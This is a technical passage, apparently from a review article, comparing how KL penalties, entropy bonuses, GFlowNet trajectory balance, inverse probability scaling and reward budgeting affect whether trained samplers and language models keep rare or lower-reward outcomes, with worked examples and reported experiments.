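The equivalence above assumes one path per outcome. A policy that builds its output step by step receives an entropy bonus at every step, and these bonuses add up to the entropy over whole trajectories. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) gives a short proof that the optimal policy then samples each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Let V(s) be the highest total of reward and entropy that a policy can still collect from the partial result s. The optimal policy takes the step from s to s′, with reward r, with probability exp[r + V(s′) − V(s)]. Multiplying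 these probabilities along a trajectory cancels every intermediate V, which leaves the exponential of the total reward times a constant.

If the total reward is log R(x), each path that ends in x has weight R(x). An outcome with n(x) paths therefore has weight n(x)R(x), which again grows with the number of paths. On the grid used by Sinha and colleagues, 35 paths led to one end point and 7 to the other, so even perfect training with an entropy bonus would have favoured the first by five to one.

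Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, proved that the link between GFlowNets and entropy-regularised training holds even when several paths lead to the same outcome. For some years, researchers had believed that it held only where every outcome has a single path. Their correction to the reward uses a *backward policy*, which assigns probabilities to the possible previous steps of any partial result, such as which fragment of a molecule was added last. The policy being trained receives the logarithm of this backward probability as reward at each step and log R(x) at the end, with the entropy weight set to 1. Each path then has weight R(x) times the product of its backward probabilities. Over all the paths to an outcome, these products add up to 1, so the outcome's total weight is R(x).

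If C has 20 routes and the backward policy treats them equally, an extra log(1/20), or −3.0, is added to each route's return. Each route's weight falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, so the 20 routes together weigh 0.05 again. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) extends the correction to other entropy weights, provided the backward terms get the same weight as the entropy, and to rewards that arrive in parts along the route. *Maximum entropy GFlowNets with soft Q-learning* (Mohammadpour, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) also obtains an exact relationship by constructing a suitable reward.

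Tiapkin and colleagues also trained samplers using standard entropy-regularised algorithms with the corrected reward. They found these samplers competitive with established GFlowNet methods and sometimes better, although earlier comparisons had favoured GFlowNets.

A language model writes each text from the first token to the last, so each exact text has only one path and needs no correction. But if the outcome is the final answer, many texts share it, and an entropy bonus favours answers that can be phrased in many ways. A KL penalty works better here because the optimum depends on the total reference probability of the texts that end in each answer, not on how many texts there are.

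### The dispute over reverse KL

Korbak and colleagues argued in 2022 that the KL penalty prevents a language model from collapsing because it makes the training target a whole distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues accept the formula for that distribution but draw nearly the opposite conclusion, because with common settings the distribution has almost all its probability in one place. Strictly, both are right. Any β above zero gives every outcome a nonzero probability, but an outcome with probability 10⁻⁴³ will in practice never be sampled.

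GX-Chen and colleagues also argue that the direction of the KL divergence is not the main cause of lost modes, since a flexible policy can match a target with many modes using either direction. A forward KL penalty gives a different family of targets, which can be broad or narrow depending on β. In the four-outcome example, a forward penalty with β = 0.1 leaves C with 2.6%, far more than the reverse penalty does, but it also leaves D with 2.4%, so it preserves bad outcomes along with good ones.

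Dymetman looks at right-or-wrong rewards, for which the target can keep every correct answer. As β falls towards zero, the target approaches what he calls the *filtered model*, which is the base model with all wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 100%. In his five-output example, the filtered model keeps the three correct outputs in their original proportions. Proportional sampling also produces the filtered model if its weights are ref(x)R(x) instead of R(x) alone, so proportional training that starts from a language model in this way keeps rare correct answers without raising their share among correct answers.

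Dymetman objects that the model may be unable to represent the filtered model. He compares four fixed policies on the five outputs, without training. The table gives their scores on the penalised objective.

| Policy | Correct | KL from base model | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Filtered model mixed with 7% wrong answers | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
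| 88% on the third output, little on the others | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| First output only | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

The filtered model scores highest at both values of β, so a policy that can match it loses no correct answer at the optimum, and GX-Chen and colleagues are right that reverse KL does no harm there. Lowering β reverses the order of the other three, because the penalty for lost variety shrinks with β while accuracy still counts in full. At β = 0.1 the best of the three is the mixture, which keeps all three correct answers in their original proportions. At β = 0.01 it is the policy that always gives the same answer.

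In a second example, which involves actual optimisation, Dymetman considers all 27 sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and counts a sequence as correct if its first and last symbols match. The policy chooses its third symbol by looking only at the second, so it cannot learn the rule in general. It can be reliably correct only by limiting which sequences it produces, for instance by repeating one symbol. When optimised exactly, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1. The filtered model would give almost half its probability to the other six correct sequences, which the policy rarely produces at either setting.

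Dymetman points out that the same limited policy could have stayed much closer to the filtered model. But the version with the best coverage of the filtered model, as measured by forward KL, is correct only 39% of the time, against 35% for the base model. With a policy this limited, a developer has to choose between variety and accuracy, and might reasonably accept the collapse to get correct answers. The severity of this conflict in large language models is unknown. Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple correctness checks, no standard language model can match the filtered model exactly, but an inexact match might still keep most of the variety.

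He also found a cause of collapse that neither explanation covers. When the policy was conditioned on both earlier symbols, and so could represent the target, gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at low β. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. This is plausible because the reward for variety is so small at low β. In the five-output example, the filtered model outscores the single-answer policy by 1.61β, which is 0.0016 at β = 0.001. A gain of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy would outweigh losing two of the three correct answers completely.

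GX-Chen and colleagues' test on a language model also supports this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random whole number, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The log-ratio formula implies that the ratio of 1s to 2s should have stayed the same as in the base model. Unless the base model hardly ever produced a 2, then, the target's shape can't explain these collapses, and the drift and chance effects described in the previous section are more likely causes.

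Whether the collapse comes from the target distribution or from training depends mostly on the rewards. If they differ by much more than β, the target is narrow, and a better optimiser only reaches it sooner. If all correct answers earn the same reward and the reference model gives them similar probability, the target is broad, and the collapse comes from the model's limits or the course of training. If the rewards are equal but the reference model strongly favours one answer, the target is also narrow, because equal rewards leave the answers' relative probabilities as they were in the reference model.

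### What the penalty does in real training runs

The discussion so far describes the intended objective, which common software doesn't always optimise. Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible text, so algorithms estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimate can be correct on average while its gradient is wrong. Subtracting the sampled log[p/ref] from the reward gives the right gradient. Adding the same quantity to the loss instead gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty doesn't change the average update, for the same reason that a constant baseline doesn't.

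GRPO adds a different KL estimate to the loss, one whose gradient matches that of a forward KL divergence computed token by token on prefixes sampled from the policy. A GRPO run therefore does not necessarily converge to p\*, and the formulas above are only a rough guide to where it ends. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with both this gradient and the correct reverse-KL gradient. At β = 0.05, the correct gradient gave an average relative improvement over the GRPO version of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. It also left the policy with lower entropy, so the more accurate model was not more varied.

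At the small β values that developers often use, the KL penalty may have little effect on accuracy. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-8B trained using GRPO with a β of 0.001 and with no penalty. The average score on five benchmarks was 59.9% with the penalty and 60.3% without it.

Jia and colleagues also varied the reward gap and β together, so that the gap divided by β, which they describe as a measure of how sharply the target separates good answers from bad, was 200, 2,000 or 5,000. In the run with the smallest ratio, accuracy levelled off later but ended lower. Even at 200, the target makes a correct answer about 10⁸⁷ times as likely as an equally common wrong one, so all three targets are practically the same. The differences between the runs must therefore come from the training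 process, such as the size of its updates relative to the penalty, rather than from the target.

Accuracy often stops improving at about the time a policy's entropy has fallen, so many researchers have tried to keep entropy high in the hope of further gains. Jia and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B for 500 steps in three ways: with ordinary GRPO, with an entropy bonus of weight 0.01 in the loss, and with the same bonus in the reward. All three runs then continued with ordinary GRPO for another 500 steps. Both bonuses raised entropy while they were active. After the bonuses were removed, those two runs returned towards the baseline, at first with somewhat lower accuracy, and neither reached a higher final plateau.

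This is evidence against the idea that an early period of high entropy leads to better results later. It is consistent with the optimum depending on the current objective, because once the bonus is removed, nothing in the objective maintains the extra spread. The test didn't cover a bonus kept on throughout training, and each setting had only one run. Jia and colleagues also measured accuracy on the single answer produced by always choosing the most likely next token, so a rare line of reasoning could have survived in one run and vanished in another without affecting the score.

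## How GFlowNet training holds each outcome at its share

With log R as the reward and an entropy weight of 1, the best policy produces C in 3.2% of its runs. To reach and hold such target shares, GFlowNet training lowers an outcome's probability when it is above its target and raises it when it is below. This correction works well as long as training keeps sampling the outcome.

### Flow through a network of choices

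Bengio and colleagues picture the construction process as a network of pipes. Water enters at an empty starting state, each construction step is a pipe, and each finished outcome x is a drain that lets out R(x) units. No water leaks, so as much flows out of every partial result as flows in, and the amount that enters at the start equals the total that drains out, Z. A sampler that chooses each next pipe with probability proportional to its flow therefore reaches x with probability R(x)/Z.

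Suppose the sampler builds A, B and C in two steps, and the designer has forbidden D. The sampler first goes to one of two partial results, L or M. From L it can finish at A or C, and from M at B or C, so C has two paths. One valid set of flows is:

| Pipe | Flow | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Start to L | 1.02 | 65.8% |
| Start to M | 0.53 | 34.2% |
| L to A | 1 | 98.0% |
| L to C | 0.02 | 2.0% |
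| M to B | 0.5 | 94.3% |
| M to C | 0.03 | 5.7% |

C receives 3.2% of the runs, 1.3% through L and 1.9% through M. Sending 0.01 units through L and 0.04 through M would give C the same total. Bengio and colleagues note that infinitely many flows are valid whenever an outcome has several paths.

The flow-matching loss compares the logarithms of inflow and outflow at every partial result the sampler visits. Each comparison involves only one partial result and its neighbours, so information about a surprisingly good outcome travels back towards the start one step at a time, over many visits. Computing the inflow also requires evaluating every partial result that could have come just before. *Trajectory balance* (2022) replaced these separate comparisons with one for each complete trajectory.

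### Trajectory balance

There are two ways to work out the flow along a trajectory τ that ends in x. The first starts from the source, where Z units enter. The *forward policy*, which is the sampler itself, gives each step a probability, and the product of these is P_F(τ), the fraction of Z that follows τ. The second starts from the drain, where R(x) units leave. The backward policy gives each step in reverse a probability, and their product, P_B(τ|x), is the fraction of x's water that came along τ. The two calculations must agree:

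Z P_F(τ) = R(x) P_B(τ|x).

For the path to C through L, the left side is 1.55 × 0.658 × 0.0196 = 0.02. The right side is also 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, because 40% of C's water comes through L.

If the equation holds for every trajectory, adding it up over all the paths that end in x gives

Z Σ P_F(τ) = R(x) Σ P_B(τ|x).

The sum on the left is p(x), the probability of ending in x by any path. The sum on the right is 1, because all the water at x came along some path. So Z p(x) = R(x). Adding this up over all outcomes shows that Z equals the sum of all rewards, since the probabilities p(x) add up to 1. Therefore

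p(x) = R(x)/Z.

The proof holds for any number of paths and any backward policy. It also doesn't require knowing Z in advance. The rewards of 10¹⁶ possible molecules would be impractical to add up, so training learns log Z as one more parameter.

The *residual* of a trajectory is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides:

δ(τ) = log Z + log P_F(τ) − log R(x) − log P_B(τ|x).

The loss is δ², and one round of training goes as follows:

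1. Sample a trajectory from the forward policy, or from a more random version of it, and add up the log-probabilities of its steps.
2. Score the outcome and take the logarithm of the reward.
3. Go back through the same trajectory and add up the backward policy's log-probabilities.
4. Compute the residual and square it.
5. Take a small gradient step on the forward policy, on log Z and, unless it is fixed, on the backward policy.

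Whitammer and colleagues found that log Z needs a higher learning rate than the policies. On a grid task they used 0.1 for log Z and 0.001 for the rest.

The gradient in the last step treats the sampled trajectories as fixed. Otherwise, the policy could lower its average loss by avoiding trajectories with large residuals instead of correcting them. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) shows that the full gradient includes a term that pushes the policy to do this, and that standard GFlowNet training omits that term.

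### A push in both directions

When an outcome has only one path, the backward probability is 1 and the residual is log[Z p(x)/R(x)]. The residual is positive when the outcome has too much probability and negative when it has too little. With Z at its true value of 1.55 and C's probability at 25%, C's residual is log(1.55 × 0.25/0.05) = +2.05, so training lowers C's probability. With C's probability at 1%, the residual is −1.17, so training raises that probability.

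Dall'Antonia and colleagues work out the average update for a policy with one logit per trajectory. In on-policy training, logit i changes at the rate

−2 p_i (δ_i − δ̄),

where δ̄ is the policy's average residual. This has the same form as the reward-maximising update, p_i (R_i − J). The difference is that δ_i includes the logarithm of the outcome's own probability, so its sign can change as the outcome becomes rarer. The table gives both updates for C, with D forbidden and A always twice as likely as B.

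| C's probability | C's residual | Push on C's logit, trajectory balance | Push on C's logit, reward maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +2.05 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| 3.2% | 0 | 0 | −0.024 |
| 1% | −1.17 | +0.024 | −0.0078 |
| 0.01% | −5.78 | +0.0012 | −0.00008 |

The two kinds of push are on different scales, so only their signs and trends are comparable. Reward maximisation pushes C down in every row, including the row where C has exactly its proportional share.

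Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that, for this simple policy and with exact averages instead of samples, on-policy trajectory balance converges to the target from any start that gives every trajectory a nonzero probability. The guaranteed rate of convergence is low, however, because it is proportional to the square of a lower bound on the rarest trajectory's probability.

### Why the push fades for rare outcomes

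When C's probability is 0.01%, its residual is five times as large as at 1%, but the push on its logit is 20 times weaker. This is because the update multiplies the residual by C's probability, which is 100 times smaller. A run that ends in C still produces a large correction, but only one run in 10,000 ends in C.

This weakness comes from a close link to reverse KL. The gradient of δ² with respect to the forward policy is 2δ ∇log P_F. In on-policy training, log Z acts as a constant baseline, which reduces noise without changing the average gradient. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) proved that this average is twice the gradient of the reverse KL divergence between the policy's trajectories and the target's. Zimmermann and colleagues derived the same result independently.

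As with other methods that minimise reverse KL, the gradient that would bring C back in an on-policy GFlowNet is therefore very small once C is nearly lost. For this reason, Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, expect on-policy training with the squared loss to settle on relatively few high-probability modes.

### What off-policy samples change

The link to reverse KL holds only for on-policy training. If the trajectories come from some other distribution q, Dall'Antonia and colleagues' formula for the change in logit i becomes

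−2 (q_i δ_i − p_i δ̄_q),

where δ̄_q is the average residual under q. The factor in front of C's residual is now the probability that training samples C, whatever the policy's own probability for it.

Suppose the policy samples C 0.01% of the time. Nine in ten training runs come from the policy, and the rest come from a replay buffer that holds A, B and C in equal numbers. C then makes up 3.3% of the training runs, and the push on its logit rises more than 300-fold, from +0.0012 to +0.39.

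Reverse KL can use such samples too, but it must multiply each by an importance weight, p_i/q_i, to correct for sampling from q. *Generative Flow Networks* points out that these weights usually make the gradient very noisy. They also cancel the benefit for C, because a run that ends in C has a weight of 0.003 in the example, which reduces its average contribution to what it would have been in on-policy training. Trajectory balance needs no weights. The choice of q changes its average update but not its minimum, because a policy with zero residuals everywhere has zero loss on any set of trajectories. As before, this guarantee holds only if q covers every outcome in the target.

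An error in log Z does more harm off-policy. If log Z is too high by c, logit i receives an extra push of −2c(q_i − p_i), which lowers the probability of outcomes that training samples more often than the policy does, regardless of their reward. The push disappears once log Z has settled, which is another reason to give log Z a high learning rate.

Besides replaying old runs, a designer can mix random steps into the policy, or start from a known outcome and use the backward policy to build a path to it in reverse. After C has been found once, the designer can use this last method to generate as many training trajectories for C as they want.

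In *GFlowNets and variational inference*, Whitammer and colleagues measured how off-policy samples affect training, using a problem small enough to solve exactly. The task was to sample networks of links between variables in proportion to how well each network accounts for 100 observations. With five variables, there are about 29,000 possible networks. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the trained sampler and the target, a symmetric measure of distance that is zero when they match exactly.

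| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy with weights | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

The two on-policy methods give similar results, as the theory predicts. With five variables, off-policy samples made trajectory balance about 500 times more accurate and made reverse KL worse. The researchers didn't track rare networks separately, but the divergence of 0.0005 would have been higher if the sampler had completely lost a group of networks with more than about 0.2% of the target's probability. On a molecule task, too large for an exact comparison, off-policy trajectory balance again matched the target best, and off-policy reverse KL did worse than its on-policy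 version.

### Outcomes with many paths

The backward policy splits an outcome's reward among the paths that lead to it, so extra paths don't raise the total. In the grid used by Sinha and colleagues, 35 paths lead to one end point and 7 to the other. If a backward policy treats the paths to each end point equally, trajectory balance gives each of the 35 paths a target probability of 1.4% and each of the 7 a target of 7.1%. Each end point then receives half the runs.

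Any backward policy leads to the right shares, as Niu, Wu and Qian (2026) explain in *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training*. Each backward policy has exactly one matching forward policy. The choice of backward policy affects only which paths the sampler uses and how easily it learns them.

In *Trajectory balance*, Whitammer and colleagues compared a fixed backward policy, which gave every possible previous state the same probability, with one trained alongside the forward policy. On a 64 by 64 grid, training converged much faster with the learned backward policy. They suggest that learning the backward policy let training settle on whichever valid solution was easiest to represent. On large grids, the sampler often made all its moves in one direction before making any in the other. For molecules, they kept the fixed policy because it is hard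 to build a network that gives the same answer for two different descriptions of one molecule.

*Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) uses this freedom to train the backward policy first, favouring paths through important substructures that several good outcomes share. It then freezes the backward policy and trains the forward policy with trajectory balance. At the minimum of the loss, the shares are the same as with any other backward policy, but most real training runs stop before reaching it, and the choice of backward policy can then matter a good deal.

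### Texts and strategies

Each exact text that a language model writes has only one path, so the backward probability is always 1 and the loss becomes

(log Z + log P(text) − log R(text))².

GFlowNet training makes the probability of each exact text proportional to its reward, but it doesn't do the same for the ideas the texts express. Suppose a theorem has two proofs, one by induction with 900 acceptable wordings and one by geometry with 100, and every wording earns a reward of 1. A perfectly trained sampler will produce the induction proof in 90% of its runs. The backward policy can't correct this, because the reward function and the loss treat the 1,000 texts as separate outcomes.

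Weighting each text by its probability under the reference model changes the target to ref(x)R(x), which is Dymetman's filtered model. An outcome's share then depends on how often the reference model produces it, rather than on how many wordings it has. If 99% of the reference model's correct proofs use induction, so will 99% of the trained model's.

A designer who wants equal treatment could instead define the strategy, or the final answer, as the outcome and treat the texts as its paths. The backward policy would then be a probability distribution over the texts that lead to a given answer. A natural choice is to give each text its reference probability divided by the total reference probability of all texts with that answer. The target then gives each answer a share proportional to its reward, whether the reference model produces it in 50% of its texts or 1%. However, the designer can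 estimate an answer's total probability only by sampling, and the estimate is least reliable for rare answers, where it matters most.

Language models need another change, because Z differs between prompts and a single learned number can't represent it. Fawkes and Hartford describe a common solution, in which several answers are sampled for each prompt and used to estimate log Z. For the target ref(x) exp(R(x)/β), the estimate is the mean of R/β − log[p/ref] over the group. Each answer's residual is then the deviation of its own value from that mean, much as in GRPO.

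The Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models were trained with a close relative of this loss. It uses the model that generated the answers as the reference and the group's mean reward in place of the estimate of log Z. The squared log-ratio loss moves each outcome to its share of whatever target the designer chooses. Here the target still weights answers exponentially by reward, so the result isn't reward-proportional sampling. If each round reached its target and the next round used the result as its reference, the weights would multiply. Starting from equal probabilities in the four-outcome task, ten such rounds at β = 1 would leave C with 0.0074%, the same as a single round at β = 0.1.

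The same caution applies to comparisons between GFlowNets and reinforcement learning. In *Trajectory balance*, Whitammer and colleagues generated antimicrobial peptides, short protein sequences of up to 60 amino acids. The reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely a sequence was to work. They took the best 100 of 2,048 samples from each method. The GFlowNet's samples had a mean reward of 0.85 and differed from each other by 18.4 edits on average. Samples from an actor-critic method with an entropy bonus, a standard kind of reinforcement learning, had a mean reward of 0.79 and differed by 7.3 edits.

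The two methods had different target distributions, though. The GFlowNet used a reward exponent of 3, which makes a sequence that scores 0.85 about 1.2 times as likely as one that scores 0.80. The other method used the unmodified reward plus an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01. If the bonus had its full effect, the higher-scoring sequence would be about 150 times as likely. Much of the difference in variety may therefore come from the targets rather than the training methods.

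### The reward exponent

When a task has many mediocre outcomes, the reward exponent determines how often the best one is sampled. Suppose one outcome has a reward of 1 and 10,000 others have rewards of 0.01 each. With an exponent of 1, the weaker outcomes have a total reward of 100, so the best one appears in only about 1% of samples. With an exponent of 2, their total falls to 1, and the best one appears in half of samples.

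| Reward exponent | Total weight of the 10,000 | Share of the best outcome | Share of each weaker outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.0099% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.0050% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.0001% |

Raising the exponent from 1 to 2 halves each weaker outcome's share and multiplies the best outcome's by 50. Raising it from 2 to 3 only doubles the best outcome's share, but cuts each weaker outcome's remaining share by 98%. Low-reward modes therefore keep a much larger share when the exponent is just high enough to make good outcomes common than when it makes good outcomes nearly certain.

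With N weaker outcomes of reward r beside a single outcome worth 1, the best outcome reaches 50% at an exponent of log N / log(1/r), which is 2 in the example. The required exponent grows with the number of outcomes and with how close their rewards are to the best one. If a task allows 10¹⁰⁰ different texts worth half as much as the best, which isn't a large number for answers a few paragraphs long, the exponent must be about 332. Such a high power would remove almost every outcome that is even slightly worse than the best. For language models, weighting by the reference model is therefore more practical, because most possible strings are gibberish and already have tiny reference probabilities.

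In the four-outcome task, a reward exponent of 2 lowers C's target share from 3.2% to 0.2%. Trajectory balance will hold C at 0.2% as accurately as it would at 3.2%, but on-policy training corrects C's share more weakly because it samples C less often.

### Zero rewards and the floor

If the designer can't rule out zero-reward outcomes in advance, each needs a floor, a tiny positive reward that keeps the residual finite. Every worthless outcome then has a share of the target, so their number matters again. With 10,000 outcomes like D and a floor of 0.001, the worthless outcomes have a total weight of 10, against 1.55 for A, B and C. They would make up 87% of the samples and reduce C to 0.4%. A floor of 0.000001 would limit them to 0.6%.

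A very low reward floor causes trouble early in training. Suppose A, B, C and D all start at 25%, and D's reward is 0.000001. D's residual is +12.9, and its squared residual is about 40 times C's. The average residual over the four outcomes is +3.4, which is above C's +2.05. Since the on-policy update compares each residual with the average, C's probability rises at first, although it is already far too high. Training corrects this once D has become rare, but until then most of the gradient goes towards lowering D's probability.

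### The 2021 experiments

Bengio and colleagues tested their first GFlowNets using flow matching, before trajectory balance existed. One test was a four-dimensional grid with eight cells along each side. The sampler starts in one corner and at each step either increases a coordinate or stops. Near the corners are 16 small regions of high reward, or modes, and all other cells have a base reward set to 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. Under the reward formula given in *Trajectory balance*, a perfect sampler would end 67% of its runs in cells with only the base reward if that is 0.1, and 2.3% if it is 0.001. The lower setting gives a more useful target but makes the grid harder to explore, because a learner has to cross a wide area with almost no reward to get from one mode to the next.

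The GFlowNet found all 16 modes faster than PPO and Markov chain Monte Carlo did. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods move at random between neighbouring outcomes, favouring those with higher rewards. Lowering the base reward slowed the GFlowNet only slightly. PPO also found every mode, but it needed an entropy weight of 0.5, far above the usual setting. Soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm with a built-in entropy term, found 10 of the 16 at best.

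In a version with several rounds of data collection, the starting data covered four modes. The GFlowNet had reached ten modes after five rounds, while the random-walk method took ten rounds to reach the same number and PPO ended with eight. Because all 16 modes have the same reward, however, the grid tests whether a method can find separate modes but not whether it keeps one with a twentieth of the highest reward.

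The researchers also trained a GFlowNet on a 30-by-30 grid using only a fixed set of trajectories, and left many cells out of the data to test generalisation. This off-policy training worked, but the sampler matched the target much better when the data covered the grid evenly than when the data came from random walks that started in one corner.

The larger test was the molecule task, in which the GFlowNet found far more high-scoring scaffolds than MARS did. Each molecule consisted of up to eight blocks from a library of 72. In the best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 different molecules with a score above 8, of which only 39 were in the data used to train the scoring model. For its main results, the team divided each score by 8 and raised it to the tenth power, which gave mediocre molecules very little weight in the GFlowNet's target. A molecule with a score of 4 had 1/1,024 the weight of one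 with a score of 8, and the minimum score of 0.01 gave a weight of about 10⁻²⁹. The team used an exponent of 4 for PPO because higher values didn't help it.

The trained model also matched this target only roughly. When Bengio and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each molecule's predicted flow against the logarithm of its target weight, the slope was 0.58 instead of 1. Taken at face value, this means the model behaved as if the exponent were about 5.8, which would give the molecule with a score of 4 about 1/56 of the weight of the one with a score of 8. They concluded that the model tended to underestimate high rewards, probably because it seldom visited high-reward molecules.

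Whitammer and colleagues repeated the molecule task with trajectory balance and found more variety among the best molecules than with flow matching, at up to five times the speed. Trajectory balance also gave a better correlation between log-reward and log-probability on molecules that the model had not seen in training. A perfect sampler would have a correlation of 1, but so would one whose probabilities were proportional to the reward raised to the wrong power, because correlation doesn't depend on the slope. A sampler can therefore score well on this measure while giving weaker molecules much more or much less than their proportional share.

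## Other objectives that keep several outcomes

GFlowNet training moves each outcome towards a target share. Several newer methods aim for something similar within ordinary reinforcement learning, without learning a backward policy. Some change the reward each run receives, and others change the divergence that measures how far the policy is from its target. Most were designed to keep equally good answers rather than poor ones, so they differ most in how they treat an outcome like C.

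### Dividing reward by frequency

Under reward maximisation, the push on an outcome's logit includes the outcome's own probability as a factor, which favours outcomes that are already common. Sinha and colleagues cancel this factor by dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, a method they call inverse probability scaling:

R̃(x) = R(x)/p(x).

The gradient treats the p(x) in the denominator as a fixed number. The policy's average scaled reward is then Σ p(x)R(x)/p(x), which is Z, and the push on logit i becomes

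p_i (R_i/p_i − Z) = R_i − Z p_i.

The push on outcome i's logit is zero exactly when p_i = R_i/Z. If C has 25% of the probability, the push on its logit is −0.34. At 1% it is +0.0345, and at 0.01% it is +0.05. Unlike the push from on-policy trajectory balance, it doesn't fade as C becomes rare. Sinha and colleagues prove that the idealised flow converges to the proportional shares. Their proof uses a quantity that decreases along the flow and equals, up to a constant, the forward KL divergence between those shares and the policy. Inverse probability scaling is therefore the same as forward-KL training, at least when the probabilities are exact.

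In practice nobody knows p(x), so the algorithm, IPS-GRPO, uses the outcome's frequency in the sampled group. Take a group of 16 runs with ten As, five Bs and one C:

| Outcome | Frequency | Reward | Scaled reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.5% | 1 | 1.6 | +0.05 |
| B | 31.3% | 0.5 | 1.6 | +0.05 |
| C | 6.3% | 0.05 | 0.8 | −0.75 |

C's advantage is still negative, and close to the −0.73 it would get without scaling. An outcome that appears in a group of 16 runs has a frequency of at least 1/16, so scaling multiplies C's reward by 16 at most. The group's mean scaled reward is always the sum of the rewards of the distinct outcomes in it, here 1.55. In a group of G runs, a single C has a scaled reward of 0.05G, which exceeds 1.55 only if G is more than 31. With smaller groups, the algorithm loses C even though the exact version would keep it at 3.2%. In a group of 64, a single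 C has a scaled reward of 3.2 and an advantage of +1.65.

This problem doesn't arise when outcomes are equally good. If every answer in a group of 16 earns a reward of 1, an answer that appears once never has a below-average scaled reward, because the group can't contain more than 16 distinct answers.

Sinha and colleagues tested graded rewards on a grid where the exact target distribution was known. In two dimensions, GRPO and FlowRL (a GFlowNet-style method for language models) put most of their probability on one of four equally good modes, although both had an entropy bonus. IPS-GRPO covered all four and reduced the distance to the target from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

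### Recovering every valid answer

The main language-model test used HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles that each have several valid answers, all of them listed. In the three tasks, the model proposes, respectively, a network of causes among four variables that fits the results of interventions, a stack of blocks that fits a view from above, and a logical expression that fits observed inputs and outputs. The reward was 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Gemma 3, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, and measured the share of all valid answers that appeared in its samples. The figures are averages over five runs.

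| Method | Causal networks | Block structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

As the researchers drew more samples, GRPO and FlowRL soon stopped producing new answers, while IPS-GRPO kept producing them. The differences are large, but every valid answer earned the same reward, so the test covers rare good answers, not low-reward ones. The comparison also includes only trained models, so it doesn't show how much of IPS-GRPO's variety the original model already had.

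The result also depends on the group size and the frequency floor. To prevent extreme rewards, the algorithm raises any frequency below the floor to the floor. The next table gives recovery rates on the causal task for different values of both settings.

| Group size | Floor of 1% | Floor of 10% | Floor of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| 8 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| 16 | 41.0% | 33.1% | 43.9% |
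| 32 | 32.1% | 35.3% | 25.6% |
| 64 | 36.5% | 39.1% | 42.2% |

With groups of four, every frequency is at least 25%, so the floor has no effect and the method barely beats GRPO. Sinha and colleagues describe the other results as a trade-off between accurate frequency estimates and stable updates. The results are too uneven to support this clearly, because a floor of 20% was best for groups of 16 and 64 but worst for groups of 32. The 43.9% in the main comparison is the best entry in this table. For a mode like C, a floor of 10% would also cap the scaled reward at 0.5, so even a very large group wouldn't prevent its loss.

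The method needs outcomes that repeat and a rule for deciding when two runs have the same outcome. If 64 essays are all different, each has a frequency of 1/64, so scaling multiplies every reward by 64, and GRPO cancels this when it divides by the standard deviation. A designer could group essays by theme or argument, but the method would then preserve variety only between the groups. The method also doesn't work directly with PPO's value network, which predicts rewards without counting outcomes.

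### Splitting a fixed reward

Jia and colleagues propose *reward budgeting*, which gives each prompt a fixed total reward to divide among its sampled answers. The algorithm subtracts the lowest reward in the group and divides what is left in proportion:

share_i = (R_i − R_min) / Σ (R_j − R_min).

An answer's advantage is its share minus 1/G. If k answers are correct and the rest are wrong, each correct answer gets 1/k. For groups of eight, the advantages compare with GRPO's as follows:

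| Correct answers | Budgeting: correct | Budgeting: wrong | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88 | −0.13 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.13 | −0.13 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.02 | −0.13 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

GRPO separates right from wrong answers equally strongly whether one answer is correct or seven are. Budgeting separates them one-seventh as strongly when seven are correct as when one is, so prompts that the model has nearly mastered have less influence on training.

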